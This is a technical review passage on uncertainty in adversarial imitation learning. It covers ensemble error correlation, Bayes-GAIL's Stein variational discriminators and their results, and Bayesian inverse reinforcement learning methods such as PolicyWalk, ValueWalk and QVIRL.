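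### What averaging removes and what disagreement misses

Averaging K rewards reduces error only to the extent that the members make different errors. To quantify this, let each member's log-odds equal the correct value plus an error with mean zero and variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors. The variance of a sum is the sum of all variances and covariances. There are K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ², and taking the mean divides the total by K²:

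Var(mean error) = [Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] / K² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With five members, the variance falls to 0.2σ² when ρ = 0, but only to 0.84σ² when ρ = 0.8. Adding members hardly helps when ρ = 0.8, since even 100 of them leave a variance of 0.802σ².

The same setup shows what disagreement measures. When ρ is not negative, we can split each error into a part common to all members, with variance ρσ², and an individual part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Subtracting one member's reward from another's cancels the common part. The expected variance between members (computed with K − 1 in the denominator) is therefore (1 − ρ)σ². For K = 5 and σ = 1:

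| Error correlation ρ | Variance of the average | Typical error of the average | Typical disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

As the correlation between the members' errors rises, the average becomes less accurate while the disagreement falls. The ensemble's uncertainty estimate can therefore be lowest when averaging has reduced the error least. The formula assumes that the errors have mean zero, and any bias shared by all members would add to the error without adding to the disagreement.

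The ensemble's members share much of their error in this way. In the heel-strike example, the log-odds of 1.10 had a standard error of 1.15 because the sample was small. Every member trains on that same sample, so five well-trained discriminators could all return values close to 1.10 and barely disagree. Random starting weights do not reproduce the chance variation in which steps the expert recorded.

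Networks can also make the same errors because they all lack the same input. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, 2026) reports an example from simulated driving. Five networks with different starting weights predicted what the car would observe next, and their disagreement controlled how much help a better-informed teacher gave. Hidden vehicles appeared as zeros in both the networks' inputs and their targets, so the networks agreed even when half the vehicles were hidden. The teacher's influence fell to its minimum within about 3,000 steps. A schedule that simply reduced the teacher's influence over time did better. Similarly, if a walking robot's discriminators receive joint angles but no information about how slippery the floor is, their agreement is not evidence that they score walking on ice correctly.

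### Other ways to make members differ

Bootstrap resampling is the most direct way to address the heel-strike problem. Each member trains on its own random sample of the demonstrations, drawn with replacement, so the members' rewards vary with the samples they draw. But a sample as large as the original dataset contains on average only 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse, so they trained every network on all the data. They cite Breiman's result for random forests that an ensemble's error depends on both the strength of its members and the correlation between them. Resampling lowers the correlation but also weakens the members.

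Resampling does more harm in imitation learning because demonstrations are scarce. It makes sense to resample whole recordings, since neighbouring steps are so alike. With three recordings, only 22% of members would receive all three, and 11% would receive three copies of the same one. Members trained on a single recording might well mistake one walker's habits for the task. Still, of the methods described here, only resampling is designed to make disagreement reflect the small number of demonstrations.

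Fixed random prior functions can preserve disagreement that weight decay would otherwise remove. Each member adds the output of a second network, whose random weights never change, to its trainable output. Training fits the sum to the recordings, while the fixed part keeps the members disagreeing elsewhere. In the flat-floor example, a fixed term pₖh would survive weight decay, so the members would still disagree at the stair. Alternatively, weight decay can pull each member's weights towards their own random draw instead of towards zero. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) attributes this method, called anchored ensembling, to Pearce and colleagues. With either method, the programmer still chooses how strongly the members disagree.

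Imitation learning can also use a fixed random function without an ensemble. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) adversarially trains a network to predict a fixed random network's output and sets the reward to exp(−h), where h is the prediction error.

Explicit repulsion adds a loss term that rewards ensemble members for differing. The Bayesian version of GAIL uses Stein variational updates, which contain such a term. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried a diversity penalty on language models, disagreement rose at every model size, but the individual models got worse, which largely cancelled the benefit. For discriminators, repulsion would be most useful on pairs far from the data, where differing doesn't reduce accuracy, but someone would have to decide which pairs those are.

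Dropout switches off random units in a network. If it stays on after training, repeated passes through one discriminator give different rewards, which takes much less compute than training K discriminators. Fort and colleagues found that networks sampled this way stayed close to the one they came from. Arulkumaran and Lillrank still used dropout in place of separate networks in DRIL, a method that rewards a learner where several cloned policies agree, because earlier work had found the two comparable there. Dropout may be enough for DRIL because the reward is +1 when the variance is below a threshold set from the expert's data and −1 otherwise, so the variance only has to be lower for familiar pairs than for unfamiliar ones. A reward that subtracts the standard deviation itself would depend more on the size of that deviation being accurate.

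### The precedent in image generation

Researchers first trained a generator against several discriminators in work on generative adversarial networks, for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. These networks use the same adversarial training as GAIL, with an image generator in place of the policy. If the discriminator becomes much better than the generator, it rejects every generated image with such high confidence that the generator receives little useful feedback.

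*Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks* (GMAN; Durugkar, Gemp and Mahadevan, 2016) trains each discriminator independently and combines their feedback with a function such as the maximum, the mean or a weighted mean. Under the mean, the generator's signal vanishes only if all discriminators reject an image. The same applies to GAIL's original reward, −log(1 − D). With a single discriminator, a robot's step that scores D = 0.01 earns a reward of 0.01. If four of five discriminators score the step 0.01 and the fifth scores it 0.5, the mean reward is about 0.15, so one higher score keeps the reward informative early in training.

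With five discriminators, training on handwritten digits reached a steady state about twice as fast as with one, and results varied less between runs. Durugkar and colleagues gave the discriminators different depths and dropout rates to keep them diverse. They also tried boosting, which combines weak discriminators into a strong one, but it produced poor images, perhaps because the combined discriminator became too strong for the generator. They argued that a finite dataset is compatible with many underlying distributions, and that several discriminators can represent several of these hypotheses. They used this argument to justify averaging the discriminators, but did not use the discriminators' disagreement to measure uncertainty.

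*Dropout-GAN* (Mordido, Yang and Meinel, 2018) introduced a method to prevent mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. The method ignores each discriminator's feedback with some probability in every round, so the generator cannot specialise in fooling a fixed set. The discriminators start from different weights and train on different parts of each batch. On small colour photographs, the best distance between generated and real images (lower is better) was 104.2 with one discriminator, 95.8 with a fixed set of five, and 89.7 when each of the five had a 50% chance of being ignored. Adding discriminators does not always help, since two fixed discriminators scored 106.5, slightly worse than one.

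Xu and Karamouzas brought the idea to imitation learning with the same motive. Citing GMAN, they use an ensemble to keep the reward from vanishing early in training and to prevent collapse when a single discriminator overfits. These precedents support averaging as a way to stabilize training, but they offer little evidence that the spread of the discriminators' scores tracks the uncertainty about the reward that the demonstrations leave unresolved.

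### What an ensemble costs, and what recent systems ensemble instead

Five fully separate networks need five times the computation, memory and storage of one. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* notes that five is a common choice and that adding more members brings diminishing returns. In adversarial imitation, total computation rises more slowly because all members share the simulation and the policy's training. If one discriminator accounts for a fraction f of the computation in a single-discriminator run, using K of them multiplies the total by 1 + (K − 1)f. With f = 0.05 and K = 5, the run takes 20% more computation. Haklidir's five small prediction networks added about 25%. Large discriminators that process images, or reward models built on language models, have a larger f, which makes shared layers more attractive.

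Recent imitation systems often use ensembles for something other than the reward. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAILOR, which trains simulated robot arms to recover from their own mistakes. SAILOR uses a learned world model to predict the results of many possible corrections. A discriminator scores the predicted states by how expert-like they are, and an ensemble of five critics estimates the reward after the predicted steps end. SAILOR averages the estimates of two critics chosen at random and subtracts a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of all five.

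The appendix describes the reward model as a single two-layer network, and the list of settings gives an ensemble size only for the critics. All five critics learn to predict sums of the same reward, so if the reward model overrates a clumsy grasp, they will all learn to overrate it. The penalty can therefore detect disagreement about how much reward lies ahead, but not whether the reward itself is right.

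SAILOR nevertheless beat policies trained by cloning on all 12 tasks. Its performance also held up when the planner considered eight times as many candidate corrections as in training, which gave it far more chances to exploit errors in the reward. Jain and colleagues repeatedly update the reward model on the system's own attempts and penalise steep changes in its output, so a single discriminator can remain useful under extensive search if training keeps correcting it. A full run of 500,000 steps took 36 hours on one GPU.

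## How does the Bayesian version of GAIL work, and what did it achieve?

Bayes-GAIL trains five discriminators as approximate samples from a posterior and rewards the policy with their average. Jeon, Seo and Kim (2018), in *A Bayesian Approach to Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, derived the method from Bayes' rule and showed that ordinary GAIL is a special case. They wanted to reduce how much practice the learner needs, which is expensive on a physical robot, rather than to measure uncertainty. An earlier method with a more stable discriminator had learned faster than GAIL, and they took this as a hint that they should improve the discriminator.

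### A posterior over discriminators

Let φ stand for all the weights of one discriminator. Suppose the discriminator labels pairs at random, attributing each pair to the expert with probability D_φ(s,a). (Jeon and colleagues use D for the learner's probability, so the formulas here swap D and 1 − D.) The probability that it labels every pair correctly is a product with one factor per pair. Bayes' rule multiplies this product by the prior p(φ):

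p(φ | all labels correct) ∝ p(φ) · ∏_expert D_φ(s,a) · ∏_learner (1 − D_φ(s,a))

The paper's name for getting every label right is the "discrimination optimality event", which Jeon (2020), in *Research Statement*, explains more simply as perfect classification. Taking logarithms gives

log p(φ) + Σ_expert log D_φ(s,a) + Σ_learner log(1 − D_φ(s,a)) + constant

The two sums are GAIL's objective for the discriminator. Under a flat prior, log p(φ) is the same for all weights φ, so the posterior peaks at the discriminator that GAIL trains towards. GAIL uses that peak as a point estimate and discards the rest of the distribution.

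How much this loses depends on the amount of data. In the earlier heel-strike example, the step occurs three times among the expert's pairs and once among the learner's. The probability of labelling all four correctly is D³(1 − D), which peaks at D = 0.75. If all values of D between 0 and 1 were equally likely beforehand, the posterior has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.18. GAIL's reward −log(1 − D) is 1.39 at the peak, while its average over the posterior is 1.28. With 300 and 100 occurrences, the two rewards differ by about 0.001.

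The difference is larger if the learner has never made the step. The likelihood D³ then peaks at D = 1, where the reward is infinite, but the posterior average is only 2.08. A real network's reward stays finite, but a point estimate based on three observations can still be far too high.

This protection comes from the prior, and Jeon and colleagues used one that is flat over the *weights*. If the discriminator's only weight is the logit itself, this prior raises the average reward in the first case to 1.83, above GAIL's 1.39. In the second case, the posterior is invalid because its total probability is infinite. This prior therefore doesn't guarantee cautious rewards when data are scarce.

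GAIL also differs from the exact posterior in how it averages over random trajectories. The exact formula averages the probability of correct labels before taking the logarithm, while GAIL averages the logarithms. Suppose that two 100-step trajectories have total log-probabilities of −10 and −50. In the exact formula's gradient, the second trajectory has about e⁻⁴⁰ times the weight of the first, so the discriminator learns almost nothing from the trajectory it classifies worse. GAIL weights both equally. Bayes-GAIL's algorithm can use either version.

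### The averaged reward

The policy is trained to prevent perfect classification. For a single discriminator, Jeon and colleagues derive GAIL's original reward, −log(1 − D), from this goal. If the goal is instead to make the discriminator attribute all of the learner's state-action pairs to the expert, the same reasoning gives the reward log D.

Bayes-GAIL replaces the single discriminator with K samples from the posterior:

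r(s,a) = −(1/K) Σₖ log(1 − Dₖ(s,a))

The paper calls the negative of this reward the predictive cost. One step in the derivation is loose. The policy should ideally minimise the logarithm of the average probability of perfect classification, but Jeon and colleagues have it minimise the average of the logarithms. The average of the logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so lowering the first doesn't necessarily lower the second.

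The substitution also affects how the reward responds to disagreement among the discriminators. Suppose four discriminators give a step 0.5 and the fifth gives it 0.99. Their average output is about 0.60, which would earn a reward of 0.91, but averaging the five rewards gives 1.48. Bayes-GAIL therefore adds a small bonus to the reward when discriminators disagree, and a cautious method would need a different aggregation rule.

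### How SVGD moves the discriminators

Sampling from this posterior is difficult because a discriminator has so many weights. For the largest task in the experiments, a simulated humanoid, the discriminator has 393 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, or 49,601 weights. Jeon and colleagues used Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which Liu and Wang (2016) developed in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent* to approximate posteriors.

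SVGD starts with a set of points, called particles, and moves them until they are spread out like the target distribution. In Bayes-GAIL, each particle is the full set of weights of one discriminator. The update for member k is

φₖ ← φₖ + (ε/K) Σⱼ [ κ(φⱼ, φₖ) gⱼ + (2/h)(φₖ − φⱼ) κ(φⱼ, φₖ) ]

Here ε is the step size and gⱼ is the gradient of the log posterior at member j. Only the gradient matters, so nobody has to compute the constant that makes the posterior sum to one. The kernel κ measures how close two members are:

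κ(φⱼ, φₖ) = exp(−‖φⱼ − φₖ‖² / h)

It equals 1 for identical weights and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate that the bandwidth h controls.

The first term in the brackets, the attraction, moves each member towards weights with a higher posterior probability. It follows a weighted mixture of all members' gradients, in which closer members count more. The second term, the repulsion, points from member j towards member k, so it pushes the two apart. Without it, all members would climb to peaks of the posterior. With one member, the repulsion is zero and SVGD becomes ordinary gradient ascent, so under a flat prior Bayes-GAIL becomes GAIL.

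The flat prior causes a problem for weights that the data don't constrain. In the flat-floor example, the gradient for the weight w₂ on step height is always zero, so nothing opposes the repulsion between the members' values of w₂. Those values would keep drifting apart during training, and the members' disagreement at a stair would depend partly on how long training lasted. A bell-shaped prior would hold the values together. Jeon and colleagues suggest trying such a prior but report results only with the flat one.

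The balance between the two terms also depends on how the code scales the loss. The log posterior is a *sum* over pairs, but classifier code usually takes the mean, which makes the attraction 1,000 times weaker relative to the repulsion when there are 1,000 pairs. *On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles* (D'Angelo, Fortuin and Wenzel, 2021) expresses the same adjustment as a temperature that divides the attraction term. At a temperature other than 1, the particles approximate a flattened or sharpened version of the posterior.

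### When SVGD becomes an ordinary ensemble

Suppose the kernel between different members is close to zero. Each member's kernel with itself is still 1, and a member doesn't repel itself, so almost the whole sum disappears:

φₖ ← φₖ + (ε/K) gₖ

Each discriminator now follows only its own gradient, as in an ordinary ensemble with a smaller step size. Liu and Wang get this case by shrinking the bandwidth to zero, and D'Angelo and colleagues get it with a kernel that is zero unless two members are identical.

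Networks with independent random weights are far apart, so a small fixed bandwidth would produce this result. The usual rule, which Bayes-GAIL follows, prevents it by adapting the bandwidth to the distances. It sets h = m²/log K, where m is the median distance between members. At that distance,

κ = exp(−m²/h) = exp(−log K) = 1/K

For K = 5 the kernel is 0.2. If all members are about equally far apart, a member's own gradient has a weight of 1 and the other four have a combined weight of 0.8. Liu and Wang designed the rule to produce roughly this balance. The members of Bayes-GAIL therefore influence each other during training, in addition to sharing one policy.

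It is less clear that this influence helps. The seventh hidden unit in one network may respond to knee angle and the seventh in another to torso tilt, so there is no obvious reason a gradient that improves the first network would improve the second. The median rule gives that gradient substantial weight however far apart the two networks are. *Adaptive Kernel Selection for Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the rule as inflexible and says it often performs poorly, though this applies to SVGD in general.

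### Results on five simulated robots

Jeon and colleagues tested Bayes-GAIL on five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, using five discriminators that started from independent random weights. They used 240 expert trajectories for the humanoid and 25 for each of the other tasks, and updated the discriminators five times per training iteration.

The comparison included two versions of GAIL, one of which used the released code's settings. The other, "tuned GAIL", shared three of Bayes-GAIL's improvements: a policy whose randomness could vary with the state, five discriminator updates per iteration, and complete expert trajectories instead of a subsample. Tuned GAIL is the more informative baseline because it differs from Bayes-GAIL mainly in having one discriminator instead of five.

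In the first experiment, the learner collected 50,000 state-action pairs per iteration. The final scores were:

| Task | State and action dimensions | Released GAIL | Tuned GAIL | Bayes-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 + 3 | 3,561 | 3,595 | 3,614 |
| Walker2d | 17 + 6 | 6,832 | 7,011 | 7,017 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 + 6 | 4,840 | 5,023 | 4,971 |
| Ant | 111 + 8 | 4,133 | 4,759 | 4,809 |
| Humanoid | 376 + 17 | 10,362 | 10,330 | 10,388 |

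Bayes-GAIL and tuned GAIL scored within about 1% of each other on every task. On Ant, tuning alone raised GAIL's score by 15%, and the five discriminators added another 1%.

Each score is the mean over 50 trajectories from the third-best of five trained policies. The standard deviations measure variation between those trajectories, not between training runs, and they don't show that Bayes-GAIL is consistently more reliable. Its standard deviation was lower than tuned GAIL's on Ant (78 versus 416) but higher on HalfCheetah (363 versus 81).

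The second experiment tested the paper's main claim, that Bayes-GAIL needs less practice. Tuned GAIL and Bayes-GAIL collected only 1,000 pairs per iteration on the three smaller tasks and 5,000 on Ant and Humanoid. At that rate, 3,000 iterations on Humanoid take 15 million practice steps instead of 150 million. Both methods learned much faster than released GAIL, which still collected 50,000 pairs per iteration. They performed about equally on Hopper, but Bayes-GAIL's advantage over tuned GAIL grew with the number of dimensions.

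The result is useful, especially for robots with many joints and sensors, but it concerns the speed of learning in the environment where the demonstrations were given. Jeon and colleagues didn't test whether the discriminators disagreed more where the reward was wrong, or whether the learned reward worked in a changed environment.

### What the reviewers questioned

NIPS 2018 (now NeurIPS) published three broadly favourable reviews with the paper. All three reviewers saw a gain in sample efficiency. Two noted that the final scores were hardly better, and one of them called the improvements modest on some tasks.

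The third reviewer asked how the number of discriminators affected the results. The published experiments always use five, so they can't show whether two would have been enough or 20 would have done better.

The second reviewer asked why a point estimate should be so brittle, and whether an experiment could explain it. The heel-strike calculation suggests one answer, since a point estimate can give an enormous reward to a step that only the expert has made. The paper doesn't compare the rewards from single discriminators and from the average on such steps, which would have tested this directly. The reviewer also asked how much extra computation SVGD requires, and the paper gives no figure. Most of the extra computation probably comes from training four more discriminators, because the kernel needs only ten distances between five networks.

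Another concern was that all five tasks used the MuJoCo simulator. The first reviewer wanted tests in other environments, to rule out that the gain depended on a quirk of MuJoCo's physics. The second reviewer also found it unclear how many runs lay behind each result. The authors clarified this in their reply, and the published paper specifies five policies each for Bayes-GAIL and tuned GAIL, but only one for released GAIL in the learning curves.

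### Bayesian inference or averaging?

Unlike tuned GAIL, Bayes-GAIL trains five discriminators with SVGD and averages their rewards. The experiment did not include five *separately trained* discriminators with the same averaged reward, so it cannot separate the effect of SVGD from the effect of averaging. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether five SVGD particles could have approximated the posterior well enough to affect the results.

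Later work on SVGD makes this doubtful. In *Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, Zhuo, Liu and colleagues (2017) ran SVGD on a standard bell curve in different numbers of dimensions. The particles found the right mean but were too close together, and the problem grew with the dimension. For a bell-shaped cloud of particles, they also proved an upper bound on the repulsion that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the dimension, so a hundred times more weights makes the bound about ten times smaller.

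Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Characterizing the High-dimensional Bias of Kernel-based Particle Inference Algorithms*, calculated how close together the particles end up. For n particles in d dimensions, with n smaller than d and both large, the variance in each dimension settles at about

(n/d) / (e − 1)

when the correct value is 1. Putting n = 5 and d = 49,601 into the formula gives a variance of 0.00006, or a standard deviation of about 0.008 instead of 1. These numbers are only an illustration, because five isn't large and a neural network's posterior isn't a single bell curve. They do suggest that five particles are far too few.

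Ba and colleagues trace the collapse to the attraction term, which is a noisy estimate when there are few particles. SVGD computes it from the same particles at every step, so the errors don't average out. Drawing fresh particles each time corrected the variance in their experiments, but required an impractical amount of computation. A later version, *Understanding the Variance Collapse of SVGD in High Dimensions* (2022), reaches the same conclusions. *Quantitative Local Convergence of Mean-Field Stein Variational Gradient Flow* (2026) adds that even with infinitely many particles, the guaranteed speed of convergence worsens exponentially with dimension unless the target distribution also becomes smoother.

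*Grassmann Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2022) describes SVGD with negligible repulsion as effectively gradient ascent on the log probability. If we ignore repulsion in Bayes-GAIL, the discriminators stop moving when the kernel-weighted sum of gradients is zero for every member. The matrix of kernel values between distinct members is invertible, so every individual gradient must then be zero, which is also the condition under which separately trained discriminators stop. The discriminators may reach different peaks, and in GAIL the changing policy keeps moving the peaks, but mixing the gradients doesn't turn the members into posterior samples.

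Even strong repulsion between weights might not produce useful disagreement, because two networks can have very different weights and compute the same function, for instance if they have the same hidden units in a different order. In small test problems, D'Angelo and colleagues found that both ordinary ensembles and SVGD on the weights failed to represent uncertainty away from the training data. Versions that compared the networks' outputs came closer to a reference posterior computed with a slower sampling method.

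Bayes-GAIL's gain may still be real. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) cites evaluations in which ordinary deep ensembles beat Bayesian methods on accuracy and on the quality of uncertainty estimates. Averaging could also explain why the advantage grew on larger tasks. With 393 inputs and 5,000 practice pairs per iteration, discriminators can fit the data in many ways, so their errors are less correlated and averaging removes more of them. Alternatively, the mixed gradients may have slowed the discriminators' training and kept them from becoming too strong for the policy, which would make the reward more informative early on.

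The closest thing to the missing comparison is in *Bayesian GAN* (Saatchi and Wilson, 2017), a paper on image generation that places posteriors over the weights of both the generator and the discriminator. As in Bayes-GAIL, the ordinary method is the point estimate under a flat prior. Saatchi and Wilson used a bell-shaped prior instead and drew samples with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which adds friction and carefully scaled noise to gradient steps. They compared the result with an ensemble of ten ordinary networks on image classification with few labelled examples.

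With 500 labels, the error rate on photographs of house numbers was 31.2% for a single network, 27.1% for the ensemble and 22.5% for the Bayesian version. Across the 16 combinations of dataset and label count, the Bayesian version had the lower average error in 11 and the ensemble in five. With 20 labels for handwritten digits, the ensemble made 1,087 mistakes and the Bayesian version 1,432, although the results varied widely between runs. Averaging therefore accounted for part of the gain on house numbers, and posterior sampling usually reduced the error further.

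That result doesn't transfer easily to Bayes-GAIL. Saatchi and Wilson trained each ensemble member on only 80% of the data, which may have weakened the ensemble. They also attribute many of the practical benefits to exploring different generators, whereas Bayes-GAIL trains only one policy. Their study shows that sampling can improve on averaging, but it used a different sampler, an informative prior and a posterior over the generator, which Bayes-GAIL leaves as a point estimate.

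For Bayes-GAIL itself, averaging is the more likely explanation, because the prior added no information, five particles were too few for the number of weights, and the policy used only the ensemble members' mean reward.

### Work since 2018

No replication or direct successor of Bayes-GAIL appears to have been published by late 2026. In the 2020 statement, Jeon still describes the method as a large improvement in sample efficiency, but the later projects listed there are about other ideas. One removes reinforcement learning from adversarial imitation, and others concern different penalties on the policy and groups of agents that learn together.

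Research on ensembles has since produced methods that address some of Bayes-GAIL's weaknesses. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) lets each network follow its own gradient and adds only a repulsion term, so networks with unrelated weights no longer share gradients. In theory, the ensemble converges to the Bayesian posterior when the repulsion term is suitable. Applying this method to GAIL would require few changes to the training loop, and comparing it with five separately trained discriminators would provide a test that the 2018 experiments lacked.

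## Is the ensemble's disagreement a Bayesian posterior over rewards?

The ensemble's disagreement usually isn't a Bayesian posterior over rewards. Such a posterior describes what the expert might want, while ordinary discriminators estimate how often the expert visits each state-action pair compared with the learner. Even if Bayes-GAIL's five discriminators had sampled their posterior perfectly, it would have been a posterior over classifiers. The Bayesian reading fits some other reward models better. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) trains ensemble members to predict rewards for partial chains of reasoning and treats each member as a separate hypothesis about the reward.

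### Bayes' rule over reward functions

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) starts with a prior P(R) over reward functions R, each of which assigns a number to every state. Someone who knows nothing about the task can use a uniform prior over some range. If most states probably don't matter, a prior that peaks at zero makes more sense. For tasks with a goal, the paper suggests a prior with peaks at both ends of the range.

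The likelihood connects rewards to actions. Let Q*_R(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally under R afterwards. The expert then chooses a with probability

P(a|s,R) = exp(βQ*_R(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*_R(s,b))

where β measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. If one of two actions is better by 1, the expert takes it 73% of the time when β = 1 and 88% when β = 2. Multiplying the prior by these probabilities for all demonstrated actions gives the posterior, up to a constant. (The 2007 derivation also treats the denominator as a constant, although it depends on R. Later papers keep it.)

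Suppose the expert reaches a fork, takes path A or path B, and the episode ends. The prior for each path's reward is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β is 1. The expert takes A 73% of the time, so A is in fact better by 1. With a normal approximation for the middle rows, the posterior narrows like this:

| Expert choices observed | Standard deviation of r_A − r_B | Standard deviation of r_A |
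|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.71 |

The choices reveal the difference between the rewards but not their average, so the uncertainty about r_A stops falling at 0.71. This doesn't matter at the original fork, but if the robot can later also stand still for a known reward of 0, there is a 24% probability that standing still is better than both paths.

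The two rewards are also perfectly correlated. Each has a standard deviation of 0.71, but the difference between them is certain. Separate error bars for the two rewards would not show this, nor would a disagreement score calculated one state-action pair at a time.

For larger problems, Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from the posterior with an algorithm called PolicyWalk:

1. Start from a random reward function on a grid of possible values and find its optimal policy.
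2. Propose a neighbouring reward function.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal. If it isn't, update it, which usually takes only a few steps.
4. Accept the proposal if its posterior probability is higher. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one.
5. Return to step 2.

In the long run, the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so the spread of the visited rewards measures uncertainty about the reward. In a 16-state environment, the samples closely resembled the set of rewards that had produced the same expert trajectory. In random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards and policies better than an earlier algorithm, even though the experts were deliberately made imperfect.

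The main drawback is the computation spent on planning, because the likelihood requires Q* for every proposed reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with N states and a uniform prior, the walk converges in a number of steps that grows roughly as N². The proof requires rewards no larger than about 1/N. They consider this harmless because one can rescale rewards afterwards, but smaller rewards with the same β make the expert look more random. Raising β to compensate makes their bound grow exponentially with N, so the N² guarantee doesn't cover a reliable expert in a large environment.

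### The average reward or the most probable one?

Given a posterior over rewards, Ramachandran and Amir recommend that the robot use the mean reward. A fixed policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return over the posterior equals its return under the mean reward. The optimal policy for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected return.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the most probable reward, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, to the posterior mean. They object that the mean averages over infinitely many rewards that conflict with the expert's behaviour. Their example is a chain of five states with true rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the first state. The expert always takes the first action. Only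 the rewards at the two ends are unknown, and both must lie between 0 and 1.

Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the mean reward made it optimal to stay in the first state, while the MAP reward gave the correct policy. The true rewards lay at or near the edges of the allowed range, so averaging probably pulled the estimates towards the middle, which made the first state look better and the last one worse.

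Choi and Kim also compared the estimates on gridworlds, where an agent moves between the squares of a grid, by measuring how much value the learned policy lost relative to the expert's. With the correct prior, MAP lost less value in all four sizes where both methods ran, such as 0.16 against 2.21 in one and 0.77 against 0.90 in another. With a uniform prior, it lost more value in one of the four, at 1.63 against 0.35. Some of these differences may have arisen because the sampler did not run long enough to estimate the mean accurately.

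The two arguments are compatible. The mean is best on average over the posterior, but it can still be worse for the true reward. In some problems the mean isn't defined. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers small state machines that compute rewards from the history of events. It uses the most probable machine because it's unclear what averaging two machines would mean.

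Both estimates discard the spread of the posterior, which is what an ensemble's disagreement is supposed to measure.

### Faster ways to compute the posterior

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid repeated planning by reversing the calculation. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and calculates the rewards from them in one step:

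R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[max_b Q(s′,b)]

This is much cheaper than finding optimal Q-values for a given reward. It also provides a gradient, which the sampler uses to make large moves that it is still likely to accept. Consecutive samples resemble each other, so the comparison below counts "effective" samples, the equivalent number of independent ones:

| States in the gridworld | PolicyWalk, seconds per effective sample | ValueWalk, seconds per effective sample |
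|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 36 | 9.00 | 0.71 |
| 144 | 246.43 | 0.77 |

At these speeds, 1,000 effective samples in the largest gridworld would take PolicyWalk almost three days and ValueWalk 13 minutes. ValueWalk also works with continuous states. On three simulated control tasks, it reached expert-level performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, an approximate method from 2021, but training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

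AVRIL is fast partly because it learns a single estimate of the Q-values. Since those Q-values largely determine the rewards, the resulting posterior is too narrow. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with QVIRL, which learns a bell-shaped distribution over all the Q-values, including the correlations between them. An approximate version of the equation above then turns this into a distribution over rewards. Training balances predicting the expert's actions against keeping the rewards close to the prior.

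The QVIRL experiments used 100 random 8×8 gridworlds, with five demonstrations of five steps each and 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference. Well-calibrated 90% intervals should contain the true reward in about 90% of states. ValueWalk's intervals did so in 88.8% of states, QVIRL's in 90.1% and AVRIL's in 52.1%. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100, policies trained on the mean rewards scored 75.4 for ValueWalk, 70.8 for QVIRL and −22.2 for AVRIL.

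QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, scoring 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method without a posterior, scored 20.0 and 740. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is therefore no longer limited to toy problems, although only the gridworld test compared QVIRL's posterior with a trusted reference.

The gridworld test also gave QVIRL the correct β and essentially the correct prior, but in practice someone has to choose both. When Bajgar and colleagues varied β, they found that with few demonstrations, QVIRL did best if it assumed the expert was less reliable than it really was. For Atari, they designed the prior by hand, combining several measures of how similar two screens look. A posterior over rewards is only as good as these assumptions, but they are explicit, so other people can check them.

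### How a discriminator ensemble differs

| | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | Ordinary discriminator ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A reward function | A classifier |
| Prior | A chosen distribution over rewards | No explicit prior; starting weights and architecture play a similar role |
| Likelihood | Probability of the expert's actions, given the reward | Probability of the correct expert and learner labels, given the classifier |
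| Data | The expert's actions, with a model or samples of how the environment behaves | The expert's pairs and the current learner's pairs |
| Still uncertain with unlimited data | Which of the rewards that explain the expert is the right one | Only the output on pairs that neither side visits |

The difference in likelihood affects what each method can infer about places the expert avoided. Q* includes the rewards that follow an action, so an expert's choice carries information about the places it avoided. In a 3×3 gridworld from the ValueWalk paper, the expert walked around an obstacle with a reward of −30. Using a model of how movement worked, ValueWalk inferred a low reward for the obstacle, even though no demonstration entered it. A discriminator doesn't plan, so it can't make this inference. The training data contain nothing about the obstacle's square unless the learner enters it,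 and then the square's reward falls whether the expert avoided a danger there or missed something valuable.

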